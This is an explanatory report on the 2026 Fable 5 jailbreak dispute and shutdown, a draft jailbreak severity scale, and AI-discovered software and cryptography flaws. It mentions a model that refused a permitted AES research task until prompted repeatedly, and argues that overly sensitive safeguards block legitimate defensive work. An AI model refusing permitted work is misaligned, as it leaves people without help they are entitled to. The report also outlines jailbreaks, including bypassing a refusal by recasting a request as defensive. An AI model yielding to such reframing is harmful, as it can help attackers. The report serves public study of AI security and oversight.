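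The calculation assumes that the bounty took 1,000 hours. According to the system card, participants made about 100,000 attempts by 5 June, which Anthropic believed was "on the order of 1,000 hours of effort". That works out to 36 seconds per attempt. The announcement gave this estimate as "over 1,000 hours". If participants spent only 500 hours, the upper limit doubles to 6 per 1,000 hours.

It also assumes that they attacked the right target, but they attacked Opus 4.8, behind safeguards similar but not identical to Fable 5's. A private contest on Fable 5 itself drew 2,000 submissions, and none succeeded. At 36 seconds each, those would total only 20 hours of work, which is compatible with a rate as high as 150 successes per 1,000 hours. The contestants may have spent much longer on each submission, which would lower that limit.

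Finally, later attackers would have to resemble the bounty's participants, and their chance of success would have to stay the same from hour to hour. Neither is likely. The participants could not automate their attacks through Anthropic's programming interface, as real attackers can, or go back to an earlier point in a conversation after a classifier had blocked them. Real attackers can also learn from one another's attempts. UK AISI's progress within days suggests that experts achieve more per hour than the average participant. But Anthropic can improve its classifiers as it sees new attacks, which would lower the success rate. To its credit, Anthropic lists most of the bounty's limitations in the system card.

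The bounty produced two narrow jailbreaks, each of which worked on a specific, simpler task that defenders also perform. By the same reasoning, 10,000 hours of similar effort should produce about 20 of them. Readers of the system card had no reason to be surprised when someone reported a narrow jailbreak in the first week.

### From the first jailbreak claims to the shutdown

Soon after the launch, a researcher posted outputs that he or she said came from a jailbroken Fable 5. According to Kovacs of SecurityWeek, Anthropic replied that some of the outputs had not come from Fable 5 and the rest contained only general information that was already public. Anthropic also said that a wider review of recent usage had found no case of anyone getting truly dangerous material past the safeguards. Readers with the right expertise could judge whether the posted material was harmless, but only Anthropic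 had the records to show where it came from or what other users had done.

While Fable 5 was offline, 0DIN, a bug bounty programme for AI systems, wrote that it already had eleven jailbreaks when one made headlines. 0DIN benefits when people believe that jailbreaks are common, and the number alone does not show whether any of the eleven was dangerous.

Amazon was a more credible critic. It sells access to Claude through its cloud service and belongs to Project Glasswing, so it stood to lose business if Fable 5 got into trouble. Feedbagel's *Amazon alert leads White House to force takedown of Anthropic's Fable 5*, a summary of press coverage, says that Amazon called administration officials on the night of Thursday 11 June to share a report on how its researchers had jailbroken the model. Kahn's *‘Fix this code’* (2026) says that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, also spoke to the White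 House by phone. Kahn found it unclear why Amazon had tested the safeguards or when it first told Anthropic. CNAS's *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), an analysis from a Washington think tank, says that officials also heard of jailbreaks by several other companies.

At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received an export-control order from the Commerce Department. It barred all foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, including those living in the United States and those who worked for Anthropic. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality right away, so it shut off both models for everyone. CNAS describes the order as the first time the government had used such powers to restrict an AI model.

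Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published the same day, said that the order gave no specific details of the security concern and that officials had offered only "verbal evidence". But Anthropic had reviewed a report that it believed had prompted the order. It wrote that the technique had identified "a small number of previously known, minor vulnerabilities" and that other public models could find them without any bypass.

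The statement did not mention that in one case Fable 5 had also produced code showing how to exploit a vulnerability. Anthropic acknowledged this eighteen days later. It may not have had that part of the evidence on 12 June, but a reader of its first statement would have thought the model had only found flaws.

Anthropic also claimed that nobody had told it of even a "concerning" narrow jailbreak "that led to a harmful result", and that everything disclosed to it was benign or minor. This is hard to reconcile with its own system card, published three days earlier, which says that UK AISI had reported malicious actions over several steps and that Trajectory Labs, which Anthropic had engaged to test the safeguards, had used a jailbreak to exploit a flaw in Firefox. Anthropic could answer that Trajectory was attacking Opus 4.8 behind Fable 5's safeguards, so the attack used only a weaker model's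 abilities, but UK AISI was testing Fable 5. The claim is defensible only if "harmful result" means damage to somebody outside a test.

### Three readings of Amazon's report

According to CNAS, the administration said the report came from a "highly credible trusted partner". *Anthropic's Fable 5 Just Got Killed by Export Controls*, a second-hand news summary, relays a claim by David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, that Anthropic had "refused" to fix the problem before the order. CNAS writes that the government acted after Anthropic did not immediately fix the jailbreak and disable access.

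Officials had some reason to be cautious. Without safeguards, the underlying model wrote Firefox exploits ten times as often as Opus 4.8, and a method that gets past the classifiers on easy flaws might also get past them on hard ones. But the government asked the public to rely on its source's reputation, without publishing evidence that anyone could test. If officials first received the report on Thursday night, they had less than a day to reproduce the results before issuing the order. An unnamed source told Axios that officials also resented Anthropic's choice of an outside reviewer, whom they considered a "radical Democrat", and that this might have prompted the order. To the extent that it did, the order is weaker evidence of how serious the flaw was.

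Anthropic privately asked Katie Moussouris, who created Microsoft's first bug bounties and serves on a Commerce Department advisory committee, for her opinion of Amazon's paper. In Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, she wrote that the researchers had used open-source code with known vulnerabilities and new code in which they had planted flaws. Fable 5 refused a direct request for a security review but did similar work when the researchers presented it as a defensive task. They then took several manual steps to turn its output into scripts for testing the patches. Moussouris concluded that this was "not a guardrail bypass" and that nobody could prevent it without making the model worse for defenders.

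Her description of the experiment is useful evidence, because Amazon could have contradicted it. It may also explain the exploit code that Anthropic later acknowledged, since a script that tests a patch often has to trigger the flaw. Her conclusion is less convincing, because by her own account Fable 5 first refused the work and then did it, which is what bypassing a safeguard usually means. Anthropic itself used the word "bypass". She argued more convincingly that attackers and defenders make the same request, so any filter that stops one will stop the other.

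Moussouris told The Atlantic that Anthropic was not paying her (quoted in Willison, 2026). But Anthropic chose her, and she had spent years negotiating to narrow earlier export controls on security tools. If another reviewer had privately told Anthropic that the paper was alarming, the public might never have heard about it.

About 100 security professionals from companies including Nvidia, Adobe and Google signed an open letter asking the government to lift the controls. Alex Stamos, a former chief security officer at Facebook, organised it. Moussouris acknowledged that the signatories had not read Amazon's paper, so they could speak with authority about how much defenders use such models but not about what Amazon had found. The letter also said that Anthropic's Mythos-class models were "not uniquely good" at finding flaws and writing exploits. This supported Anthropic's case against the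 order but was in tension with the company's launch announcement, which said that Mythos 5 had the strongest cybersecurity capabilities of any model in the world.

### Fable 5's return and Anthropic's rebuttal

The government allowed a set of US organisations to use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls on both models on 30 June. Fable 5 returned the next day with an additional classifier. In Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company set out why it considered the flaw minor and the new safeguards strong:

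| Anthropic's claim | Who did the testing | What the named outsiders have said |
|---|---|---|
| Weaker models reproduced Amazon's results | Anthropic | Moussouris agrees, but Anthropic quotes nothing from Amazon |
| The new classifier blocks "the specific technique" in over 99% of cases | Anthropic names no outside tester | Anthropic attributes the figure to nobody else |
| US government testers agree that the safeguards are "extraordinarily strong" | The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) | The words are Anthropic's, with no quotation or figure from CAISI |

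Anthropic said that many less capable models found the same vulnerabilities as Fable 5, including Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. It gave the exploit task to eight models, and all of them, including Claude Haiku 4.5, produced the same demonstration. Amazon was working with Anthropic on the review and could have objected if this were false. Outsiders could also check the claim easily if they had Amazon's test files, since anyone can buy access to most of the eight models.

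If the claim is true, Amazon's results gave attackers nothing new, but its method could still be harmful. The researchers had tested the method on known and planted flaws, which are sensible choices for a safe demonstration but are also the flaws that weaker models are most likely to find. The government was presumably worried that attackers could use the same method to find flaws with Fable 5 that no weaker model could find. Anthropic wrote that the technique "did not expose any unique Mythos-level cyber capabilities", but did not say whether anyone had tried it on flaws that only a Mythos-class model can find, a test that would have done much to settle the dispute.

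Anthropic did not say how many cases its 99% figure was based on or how much they varied. If just under 1% of attempts still succeed and attempts are independent, an attacker needs about 69 attempts for an even chance of at least one success. Anthropic says, however, that what gets through is too vague to help with an attack. How well the classifier stops other techniques is more uncertain. A classifier trained on Amazon's technique could miss close variants of it, just as Oracle's patch missed close variants of Litchfield's example.

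Anthropic did disclose that the classifier flagged harmless requests more often "during routine coding and debugging tasks". This is believable because Anthropic was telling programmers that its product had become worse. In Luta Security's *Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders*, Moussouris cited the admission as proof that her warning had been right. Neither she nor Anthropic gave a number, so readers cannot compare what defenders lost with what attackers lost.

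The claim about CAISI would be the most persuasive of the three if it came from CAISI itself. CAISI belongs to the department that had ordered the shutdown, so it had no obvious reason to flatter Anthropic. Anthropic is also unlikely to have invented the opinion, because CAISI could have denied it and Anthropic still needed the government's permission to expand access to Mythos 5. But readers cannot see any test behind the phrase "extraordinarily strong". UK AISI's findings in the system card are far more informative, because the institute chose the words, described what it had broken and listed the limits of its tests.

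The Commerce Department's decision to lift the controls is separate evidence that it was satisfied, but does not show why. Anthropic had also promised the government earlier access to new models, prompt notice of significant jailbreaks, and computing power for testing and research.

Four weeks after the return, the research organisation FAR.AI published an independent test of four leading models. It attacked them under identical conditions and estimated how much an attacker would have to spend to jailbreak each one reliably for help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports that Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol withstood every attack FAR.AI ran, with no universal jailbreak below an estimated $14,000. FAR.AI did jailbreak the other two models, Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The estimated costs for the four models differed by a factor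 of more than 100.

FAR.AI's result is the best public support for Anthropic's claim that Fable 5's safeguards were unusually strong. The testers chose the attacks, they tested competitors the same way, and a price is easier to interpret than a count of hours. But $14,000 would not deter a criminal group that expected to earn a million dollars from an attack. FAR.AI was also looking for universal jailbreaks, so its result has little bearing on narrow ones like Amazon's. In November, Anthropic judged its classifiers inadequate for the stronger models it was holding back.

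### A scale for grading jailbreaks

Anthropic and the government had no agreed way to describe how bad a jailbreak was. After Fable 5's return, Anthropic published a draft Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale that it had been working on with its Glasswing partners. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* describes the draft as modelled on the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, the ten-point scale that Anthropic had used for Guan's finding.

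The draft scores a jailbreak on four axes:

- *Capability gain*: how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond the tools already available. The maximum is 4, for output that matches a human expert or greatly speeds one up.
- *Breadth*: how many kinds of target or task it works on. A technique that works on only one vulnerability scores 0.
- *Ease of weaponisation*: how little skill and effort an attacker who knows the technique needs to turn it into a working attack.
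- *Discoverability*: how easily an attacker can learn the technique. A public one gets full marks, and one that a trusted reporter keeps confidential after months of specialist work gets 0.

The sum determines a level from CJS-0 (informational) through low, medium and high to CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below. Assessors may raise the level if the formula underestimates the danger, but may not lower it. If capability gain is 0, the jailbreak is rated CJS-0 without scoring the other axes.

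Anthropic illustrates this rule with Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used logging software, disclosed in December 2021. If a jailbreak had led a model to find Log4Shell that month, when no other tool could, the capability gain would have been large and the severity high. If a jailbreak leads a model to find the same flaw today, the attacker gains nothing, because every security scanner already detects it. The capability gain is therefore 0, and the jailbreak is rated CJS-0.

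Amazon's finding can be scored the same way. On Anthropic's account, weaker models could do everything that Fable 5 did, so capability gain is 0 and the finding is CJS-0. Its scores on the other axes would be higher. The technique worked on several flaws, and it would now get the maximum score for discoverability because the press has described it. If somebody showed that it also worked on flaws that only a Mythos-class model can find, capability gain might rise to 3 or 4, and the other scores would then affect the rating. The dispute is therefore about the capability gain score, which Amazon's experiment could not settle.

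This is a merit of the scale. If it had existed in June, officials and Anthropic could at least have identified the experiment they needed. But the zero rule can penalize careful researchers. Someone who demonstrates a bypass on old or planted flaws, to avoid creating anything dangerous, will score 0 unless the assessor also tries the technique on harder targets.

The developer would usually be the assessor. Anthropic wrote the draft just after losing its best product for almost three weeks over a finding that the draft would grade as CJS-0. That does not make the rule wrong, since an attacker gains nothing from a capability that is freely available. But the developer would choose which other models to compare with and how hard to test them, and both choices affect the score. The ban on lowering a level does not help if the developer has already scored capability gain too low.

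CNAS had proposed a similar scale a few days earlier, but with the government as assessor. CAISI and the National Security Agency would reproduce each reported jailbreak, test it on models from across the industry and judge its severity. One of CNAS's axes, depth, measures whether a jailbreak works only on single questions or also on long autonomous tasks. The CJS scale has no such axis, although UK AISI's findings about Fable 5 differed in just this respect. Government assessors would not be neutral either, because they would sometimes be reviewing their own department's decisions. But two assessors with opposite interests would be harder to fool than one, and outsiders could use disagreements between their scores to decide which jailbreaks to examine more closely.

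A score is also of little use to outsiders unless they see it. Anthropic gave Guan's flaw a critical score in private and published no advisory. The draft contains no promise to publish CJS scores.

Anthropic described the draft as early and invited comments, and it does not appear to have published a later version. But it has changed its policy on the underlying behaviour. In the system card for Fable 5.1, a later model, Anthropic wrote that the safeguards block the same risky exchanges as before but "will allow vulnerability discovery" in source code. Some of the work that Amazon could obtain in June only by getting past a classifier therefore now seems to be permitted. This supports Anthropic's position that the behaviour was never very dangerous, although the decision to permit it was also Anthropic's.

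### What the order teaches developers about reporting flaws

Anthropic complained that applying the government's standard to everyone would "essentially halt all new model deployments". It had an interest in saying so, but the system card lists two narrow jailbreaks found in 100,000 attempts, which suggests that any developer who looks hard enough will find some. If a company can lose its product over one jailbreak, it has less reason to look for them or disclose the ones it finds.

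Suppose a developer's own staff discover a jailbreak. If the company announces it, bad publicity will cost $2 million. If it repairs the flaw quietly, there is a 10% chance that the story comes out later and does $50 million of damage, an expected cost of $5 million, so the company announces the flaw. Now add a 5% chance that officials respond to the announcement by suspending the model, at a cost of $400 million. The expected cost of announcing rises by $20 million to $22 million, and the company keeps quiet. For it to choose to announce the flaw again, the penalty for being caught hiding it would have to exceed $220 million. These figures are invented, but they show how a small chance of a very large penalty can outweigh the ordinary reasons for disclosing a flaw. The software vendors that Telang and Wattal studied risked far less when a flaw was announced.

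The effect is worst for minor flaws. A company can safely report a trivial jailbreak if it expects officials to distinguish it from a dangerous one. If it doubts that they will, it has reason to hide both, and outsiders can then infer less from its silence than before. A developer may also become more selective about who tests its models, preferring contractors who have signed confidentiality agreements to partners who might call the White House.

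But developers could instead conclude from these events that their best protection is to fix reported flaws quickly. Anthropic did not announce Amazon's finding, so it was not punished for candour. When it did publish something unflattering, UK AISI's jailbreak, no order followed in the next three days. If Sacks was right that Anthropic refused to fix the flaw, the government was punishing a slow repair. The public record does not show which explanation is correct, and that uncertainty is itself a deterrent, because companies cannot tell what they must do to avoid punishment.

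The order may also have mattered less than it appears to. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that OpenAI was also asked to limit its newest model, GPT-5.6, to vetted partners. If officials restrict powerful models whether or not anyone has reported a flaw, reporting one adds less to a developer's risk.

Anthropic's conduct since June gives mixed evidence about whether it is open about flaws. When Fable 5 returned, the company opened a new programme for researchers to report jailbreaks and said it was setting up a team to monitor reports around the clock. But it announced these measures as it emerged from negotiations with the government, and its promise to notify officials covers only "significant" jailbreaks, with the company deciding which ones qualify.

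Moussouris thinks the main effect will be on the models. She wrote in July that every American developer was under pressure to adopt oversensitive safeguards to avoid being singled out for a similar order. She offered no measurements, and Fable 5.1's looser rules suggest the pressure on Anthropic eased. Still, she identifies a harm that a count of reported flaws would miss, because a developer can prevent embarrassing reports by blocking legitimate work.

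Amazon's cloud customers lost Fable 5 along with everyone else, so the next reseller that discovers a jailbreak may tell only the developer. That would give the developer time to fix it but leave officials and the public dependent on the developer's account.

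## AI security findings announced with the details withheld, 2026

Anthropic had an interest in calling Amazon's jailbreak minor, because the flaw was in its own product. AI developers have the opposite incentive when their models find flaws in other people's products, since alarming discoveries make the models look more capable. They also have a good excuse for withholding the details, which could help attackers if the flaw is unpatched. Anthropic made several announcements of this kind between April and December 2026, the last with OpenAI. Outsiders could check some of the findings by running a program, but for others they had to rely on the companies' word and on the behaviour of people who knew the details.

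### Thousands of flaws found by Mythos Preview

On 7 April Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it considered too good at attacking software to release to the public. Bruce Schneier and David Lie write in *Mythos and Cybersecurity*, on Schneier on Security, that Anthropic gave access to roughly 50 organisations, including Microsoft and Apple, through Project Glasswing. Anthropic said the model had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser.

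Anthropic described a few of the flaws in detail. One was a buffer overflow in the FreeBSD operating system, the kind of error Litchfield had found in Oracle's software. According to Artificial Intelligence Pulse (2026), an attacker without a password could use it to take complete control of a machine. An expert can test such a description on an old copy of FreeBSD. Anthropic was still reporting other FreeBSD flaws to the people who could fix them, and for these it published cryptographic hashes instead of descriptions.

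A hash function is a procedure that turns a text of any length into a short string of characters. Anthropic used SHA-3, a public standard, one common version of which produces 64 characters. The same text always gives the same string, but changing a single comma gives a completely different one. A developer can use this to commit itself to a report that it cannot yet publish:

1. The developer writes the report and adds a long random number.
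2. It runs the whole text through the hash function and publishes the resulting string, but keeps the text secret.
3. After the flaw's maker releases a patch, the developer publishes the text, including the random number.
4. Anyone can run the text through the same function and check that the result matches the string published earlier.

In practice, nobody can work backwards from the string to the report. The random number stops an attacker from hashing thousands of likely descriptions of a FreeBSD flaw and looking for a match. The developer cannot prepare two different reports with the same hash and choose between them later, because finding such a pair would take about 2¹²⁸ attempts, or roughly ten billion billion years at a trillion attempts a second.

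A match proves that the text existed by the date the hash appeared, provided someone else kept a copy of the page. This can help settle who found a flaw first, as the dates in Anthropic's public code did when Guan reported a sandbox flaw the company had already fixed. A match does not prove that the report is correct, that the flaw is serious or that nobody else knew about it. Readers also cannot count flaws by counting hashes, because a hidden report may cover several flaws or repeat one described in another report.

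The developer also chooses which reports to reveal. Suppose it publishes 100 hashes and reveals 40 reports over the next year, all of them about serious flaws. Readers cannot tell whether the other 60 describe flaws that still need a patch or false alarms that the developer would rather not disclose. Publishing a hash takes almost no effort, so until the report is revealed, the hash is little better than an unsupported claim. It would be stronger evidence if the developer also promised to reveal the report by a certain date, whatever it contained.

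### What the 198 reviews could support

Anthropic had not checked all of the thousands of flaws by hand. Its contractors reviewed 198 of the model's reports and agreed exactly with the model's severity rating for 89% of them. The Tom's Hardware article *Anthropic's Claude Mythos isn't a sentient super-hacker, it's a sales pitch* objected that the claim of thousands relied on "just 198 manual reviews".

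How Anthropic chose the 198 reports matters more than how many it chose. If it picked them at random, the rate of agreement across all the reports is probably between about 85% and 93%. Out of 3,000 reports, the contractors would then agree with at least about 2,500, and some of the rest could still be real flaws with a different rating. But if Anthropic sent the contractors its most convincing reports, readers can infer little about the others from the 89% rate.

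Schneier and Lie wanted to know how often the model had raised false alarms before anyone filtered its output. They noted that researchers had found a problem with similar models: an AI that detects nearly every real bug also reports plausible flaws in code that programmers have already fixed. Suppose a model examines 10,000 pieces of code, of which 100 contain a serious flaw. It catches 95 of these but also flags 5% of the 9,900 sound pieces, or 495. Only 95 of its 590 alarms, about 16%, are real. If Anthropic discarded most of the false ones first, its contractors could still agree with nearly every report they saw. The flaws would be real, but finding them would have taken much more human work than a reader would infer from the 89% agreement rate.

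Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, made the same complaint about false alarms and added that Anthropic had not compared the model with existing automated security tools. These tools, including the fuzzers that Microsoft used to search for variants, have long found flaws cheaply. Without a comparison, readers could not tell how many of the thousands of flaws older methods could have found. Khlaaf also thought that withholding the model served Anthropic's "safety first" image while preventing experts from validating its claims. Another commentator, Ajder, disagreed that this was "security theatre" and found the claims substantial.

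Anthropic itself published some less flattering details. Tom's Hardware pointed out that the company conceded a 16-year-old flaw in the video software FFmpeg was not critical and would be hard to exploit. In a test on more than 7,000 open-source projects, Mythos Preview caused crashes in about 600 cases and found 10 severe flaws. These details deserve more trust than the headline number because they make the model look less formidable. Anthropic also reported a much more impressive result, that the model had turned flaws in the Firefox browser into 181 working attacks, compared with two for its previous flagship model.

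Schneier on Security reports that the security company Aisle reproduced many of Anthropic's published examples with smaller, cheaper models that anyone could use. This makes it more likely that the flaws were real and less likely that only Mythos Preview could find them. But anyone repeating a published discovery knows in advance which program contains a flaw, which makes the search much easier.

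### What later tests added

Ten days after the announcement, it was too early to judge Anthropic's claims by the number of critical CVEs that had appeared. Even vendors working to Project Zero's 90-day deadline had taken about two months on average to fix a flaw. Yet a reader commenting on Schneier and Lie's essay that day argued that there was no evidence for the claims because no large number of critical CVEs had appeared.

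Outside tests soon supported Anthropic's description of the model's skill. UK AISI ran its own evaluation, summarised in OODA Loop's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, and called the model "a step up" in a field that was already improving rapidly. In May the institute tested a newer version on two cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for practising attacks. ARY News' *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* reports that the model completed one range in 6 of 10 attempts and the other, which no model had completed before, in 3 of 10.

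UK AISI builds its own tests and has no model to sell, so its results are better evidence of skill than Anthropic's chosen examples. But they do not confirm the number of flaws, because breaking into a simulated network is a different task from finding thousands of unknown errors in real software.

In May, Anthropic's researchers wrote in *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) that their main concern had been the model's ability to turn flaws into complete attacks, rather than the number. In August, Anthropic announced in *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) that customers could use the model's successor through a product called Claude Security. It also announced a $35 million fund to help secure open-source software. The decision to market the successor does little to show whether the April announcement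 was a sales pitch or a sincere attempt to give defenders a head start, because a developer with either motive might have widened access in stages.

### Attacks on HAWK and AES

The flaws announced in April were mostly programmers' mistakes. In July, Anthropic announced that Mythos Preview had also found weaknesses in the mathematics of cryptography, the methods that keep data secret and prove who sent it. Here outsiders could check much more, although not equally well for each result. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes these three, among others:

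| Target | Result | Whether the attack can run |
|---|---|---|
| HAWK-256, a small version of a proposed signature scheme | Work needed to recover a key fell from 2⁶⁴ to 2³⁸ steps | Yes, and Anthropic published demonstration code |
| AES-128 with 7 of its 10 rounds | 200 to 800 times faster than the best earlier attack | No, it needs far too much data and computing |
| LEA, a cipher for small devices, with 13 of its 24 rounds | Recovers a key in under an hour on a desktop computer | Yes, but Anthropic had not yet published the method |

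HAWK is a digital signature scheme, which lets a computer prove that a message is genuine. It was a candidate in a competition by NIST, the US standards agency, to find schemes that would resist quantum computers. Experts had reviewed it for two years. Mythos Preview took about 60 hours and roughly $100,000 to find an attack that makes HAWK-256 about 67 million times easier to break. Larger versions of HAWK remain impractical to attack.

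Matthew Green, a cryptographer who writes the blog Cryptography Engineering, explained that outsiders could easily verify this result because anyone can run the code and see whether it recovers a key. HAWK's designers had also published a weakened version as a challenge, and the attack breaks it within hours. Because the designers set the challenge, Anthropic could not have picked an unusually easy one.

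The AES result was much harder to verify. AES, the most widely used cipher for encrypting data, scrambles each block of data in repeated rounds. Cryptographers often study versions with fewer rounds to learn how close an attack might come to breaking the full cipher. The new attack on seven rounds needs 2⁸⁹ operations, which would take about 20 million years at a trillion operations per second. The attacker must first get the victim to encrypt 2¹⁰⁵ messages of the attacker's choosing.

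Nobody can time such an attack, so the claimed speed-up depends on counting its steps correctly on paper. If the count omits some work in a step that the attack repeats many times, much of the improvement could disappear. Green wrote that it was unclear how real the speed-up was, and described it as a modest improvement on research from 2013.

Anthropic acknowledged that Mythos Preview devised the AES attack in a week, but that two researchers, neither an expert in cryptography, needed nearly a month to become confident it was correct. This makes the AES result less certain, and Anthropic had little reason to exaggerate its own doubts. In Green's experience, models are better at producing results that look real than real ones. Readers should therefore trust an attack that runs much more than a small improvement that exists only on paper.

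The LEA result falls between the two. Anthropic's researchers could encrypt messages with a random key, give the attack only the encrypted messages, and check whether it recovered the key. Outsiders could not repeat this in July because they did not have the method. But they could have chosen their own key and asked Anthropic to recover it, which would have tested the claim without revealing how the attack worked.

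### Machine-checked proofs about lattices

On 30 November Anthropic published four papers on lattice cryptography, with proofs checked in Lean, a language that lets a computer verify every step of a mathematical argument. Lattices are regular grids of points, often in hundreds of dimensions. NIST has based two new standards on them, ML-KEM for agreeing on secret keys and ML-DSA for digital signatures. Both are post-quantum standards, meant to withstand a future quantum computer that could break the cryptography in general use today.

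The most prominent result is a new quantum attack on certain lattice problems of the kind that underlie these standards. Anthropic shared the papers with members of the Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), a panel of outside experts, two weeks before publishing them. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), published the same day as the papers, concluded that the attack requires vastly more computation against the standards than known attacks, which are themselves far from practical.

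A new attack can be mathematically important even if it is slower than the old ones at smaller key sizes, because mathematicians care about how the work grows as the keys get larger. Suppose the old attack takes 2 to the power 0.3n steps for a problem of size n, and the new one takes 2 to the power (log₂ n)³. At a size of 512, the old attack needs about 2¹⁵⁴ steps and the new one 2⁷²⁹, so the new one is useless. At a size of 8,192, the old attack needs about 2²⁴⁵⁸ steps and the new one 2²¹⁹⁷, so the new one is faster, though still far too slow to be practical. These formulas are invented, but the actual result is similar in kind. CIRG explained that enlarging the standards in a certain way would add much less security against quantum computers than experts had believed.

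Lean determines whether the proofs are correct, but people still have to decide what the theorems mean for real systems. Green had warned in July that such proofs are highly sensitive to how the theorem is formulated. Number 10's *AI Math Breakthroughs and the Reality of Post-Quantum Cryptography* (2026), a post on a personal blog, similarly noted that a formally correct proof need not match every published claim. For example, a theorem might count only some of an attack's costs, and a newspaper might report the result as a practical break.

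Anthropic wrote that the results had no practical consequences for today's systems but lowered its long-term confidence in this kind of lattice. CIRG agrees with the first point and gives some support to the second, since it expects the attack to improve soon. The day after publication, Ryan (2026), in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*, also explained that the results do not break lattice-based cryptography. Experts could correct an exaggerated reading this quickly because the papers were public.

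### A discovery without a named algorithm

On 2 December the US National Security Agency (NSA) urged operators of the government's most sensitive networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to post-quantum cryptography. It said AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography already in use, but did not make clear whether it meant Anthropic's lattice papers. In a joint statement the same day, the NSA and two other US agencies said recent advances did not present "an immediate and widespread threat" to that cryptography.

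Three days later, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI published a joint statement. It said that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had "separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet". The weaknesses were in the mathematics and were unrelated to the lattice papers. The companies said the weaknesses did not affect NIST's post-quantum standards and were not an immediate threat to the public. They named no algorithm and withheld their methods and the exact dates of their discoveries.

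The two competing companies did not write that they had found the same weakness. Finding the same one would be good evidence that it was real and would suggest that other developers could find it, but if they found different ones, neither discovery confirms the other. Outsiders also have only the companies' word that the discoveries were separate.

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) provided better confirmation. Its chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, told journalists that the "discovery is new, and that discovery is valid" (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*). The NCSC sells no AI models and would damage its reputation with experts by endorsing a false result. But it had learned of the discovery from its US partner through classified channels, and Whitehouse's remarks do not make clear whether British mathematicians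 had reproduced the result or accepted American assurances.

The NSA's advice is also informative. The agency spies on foreign communications as well as protecting American ones, so it gives up something when it publicly urges the world's software makers to abandon weak cryptography. Its explicit reference to the companies' discoveries is stronger evidence than its timing. Otto (2026) notes in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* that new national security purchases would have to use quantum-resistant methods from 1 January anyway, so the agency already had a reason to remind people in December.

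Readers should not count all these sources as independent. If two companies and two agencies each provided separate evidence with a likelihood ratio of 5, the combined ratio would be 5 × 5 × 5 × 5, or 625. If the NCSC had repeated the NSA's judgment and the companies had agreed on a joint account, the ratio might be closer to 5 × 5, or 25. That would still be substantial evidence that some weakness exists. The reassurance about its severity is less independent, because the US agencies said they reached their assessment "in consultation with these technology companies".

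The companies' own plans are also evidence. They said they would move their systems to post-quantum cryptography in the first half of 2027, instead of several years from now, and critical systems sooner. Hurrying costs money and takes engineers away from other work, which makes less sense for a company that knows of no weakness. Outsiders can check part of this promise, because anyone who connects to a company's website can see which method it uses to agree on a key, but they cannot see its internal systems. The NCSC, by contrast, kept its existing target of the end of 2030 for the highest-priority systems, which suggests it did not expect an attack soon.

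The reassurances also do not rule out all danger. An attack that one government could already use against a few targets would be immediate but not "widespread". The companies denied only a threat "to the public". Whitehouse went further and said there was "no immediate threat", but he also expected exploitation to remain "the domain of national security". These statements are consistent with a weakness that criminals could not afford to exploit but a wealthy state eventually could. The NSA added that adversaries are already collecting encrypted data to read later, so information that must stay secret for many years is at risk before anyone can carry out the attack.

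### Whether the secrecy was justified

Tsai (2026), in *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*, collected some outsiders' attempts to work out which algorithm was affected. Matthew Prince, who runs the network company Cloudflare and said it had received a briefing, advised people to assume that the problem covered anything using RSA or elliptic curves, the two main kinds of public-key cryptography now in use. Filippo Valsorda, a cryptography engineer, inferred from the NSA's advisory that common 256-bit elliptic curves were probably broken or much weaker than thought, while RSA might work as a temporary solution.

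The NSA had told operators to remove several widely used methods, and suggested 3,072-bit RSA as a possible stopgap. But Matishak and Martin (2026) point out in *Feds* that the agency did not say anyone had weakened the methods on its list, and that none of them is currently approved for national security systems. The agency might have written a similar list if the discovery had concerned something else, so the list is weak evidence for Valsorda's guess.

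The companies had good reasons to say little. A software maker can often fix a flaw within weeks, and a 90-day disclosure deadline puts useful pressure on it. But replacing a cryptographic method means changing an enormous number of websites, devices and programs. Even Anthropic and OpenAI, which know what the weakness is, gave themselves until the middle of 2027. If they had published the attack after 90 days, most users would still have been exposed.

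The algorithm's name alone could help an attacker. When Anthropic first asked Mythos Preview to attack AES, the model refused to try seriously on the grounds that improvement was impossible, and a researcher had to keep prompting it to look for something new. An attacker who knows that a particular algorithm has a weakness already knows that the search is worthwhile. The HAWK attack cost only about $100,000, and Green observed that it combined tools experts already knew.

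But secrecy also had drawbacks. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’*, describes online speculation that banks and large parts of the internet were days or weeks from being vulnerable. Caputo, Pantazi and Kay (2026), in *The world is not ending*, report that Bitcoin plunged and cybersecurity shares soared as investors tried to interpret the warnings. For most organisations, the advice would be to adopt the post-quantum standards whichever algorithm was weak. Those with equipment they cannot upgrade for years have a harder choice. They may need a temporary replacement, and if Valsorda is right, some could make themselves safer by moving from elliptic curves to RSA. But that move would make them less safe if the weakness is in RSA.

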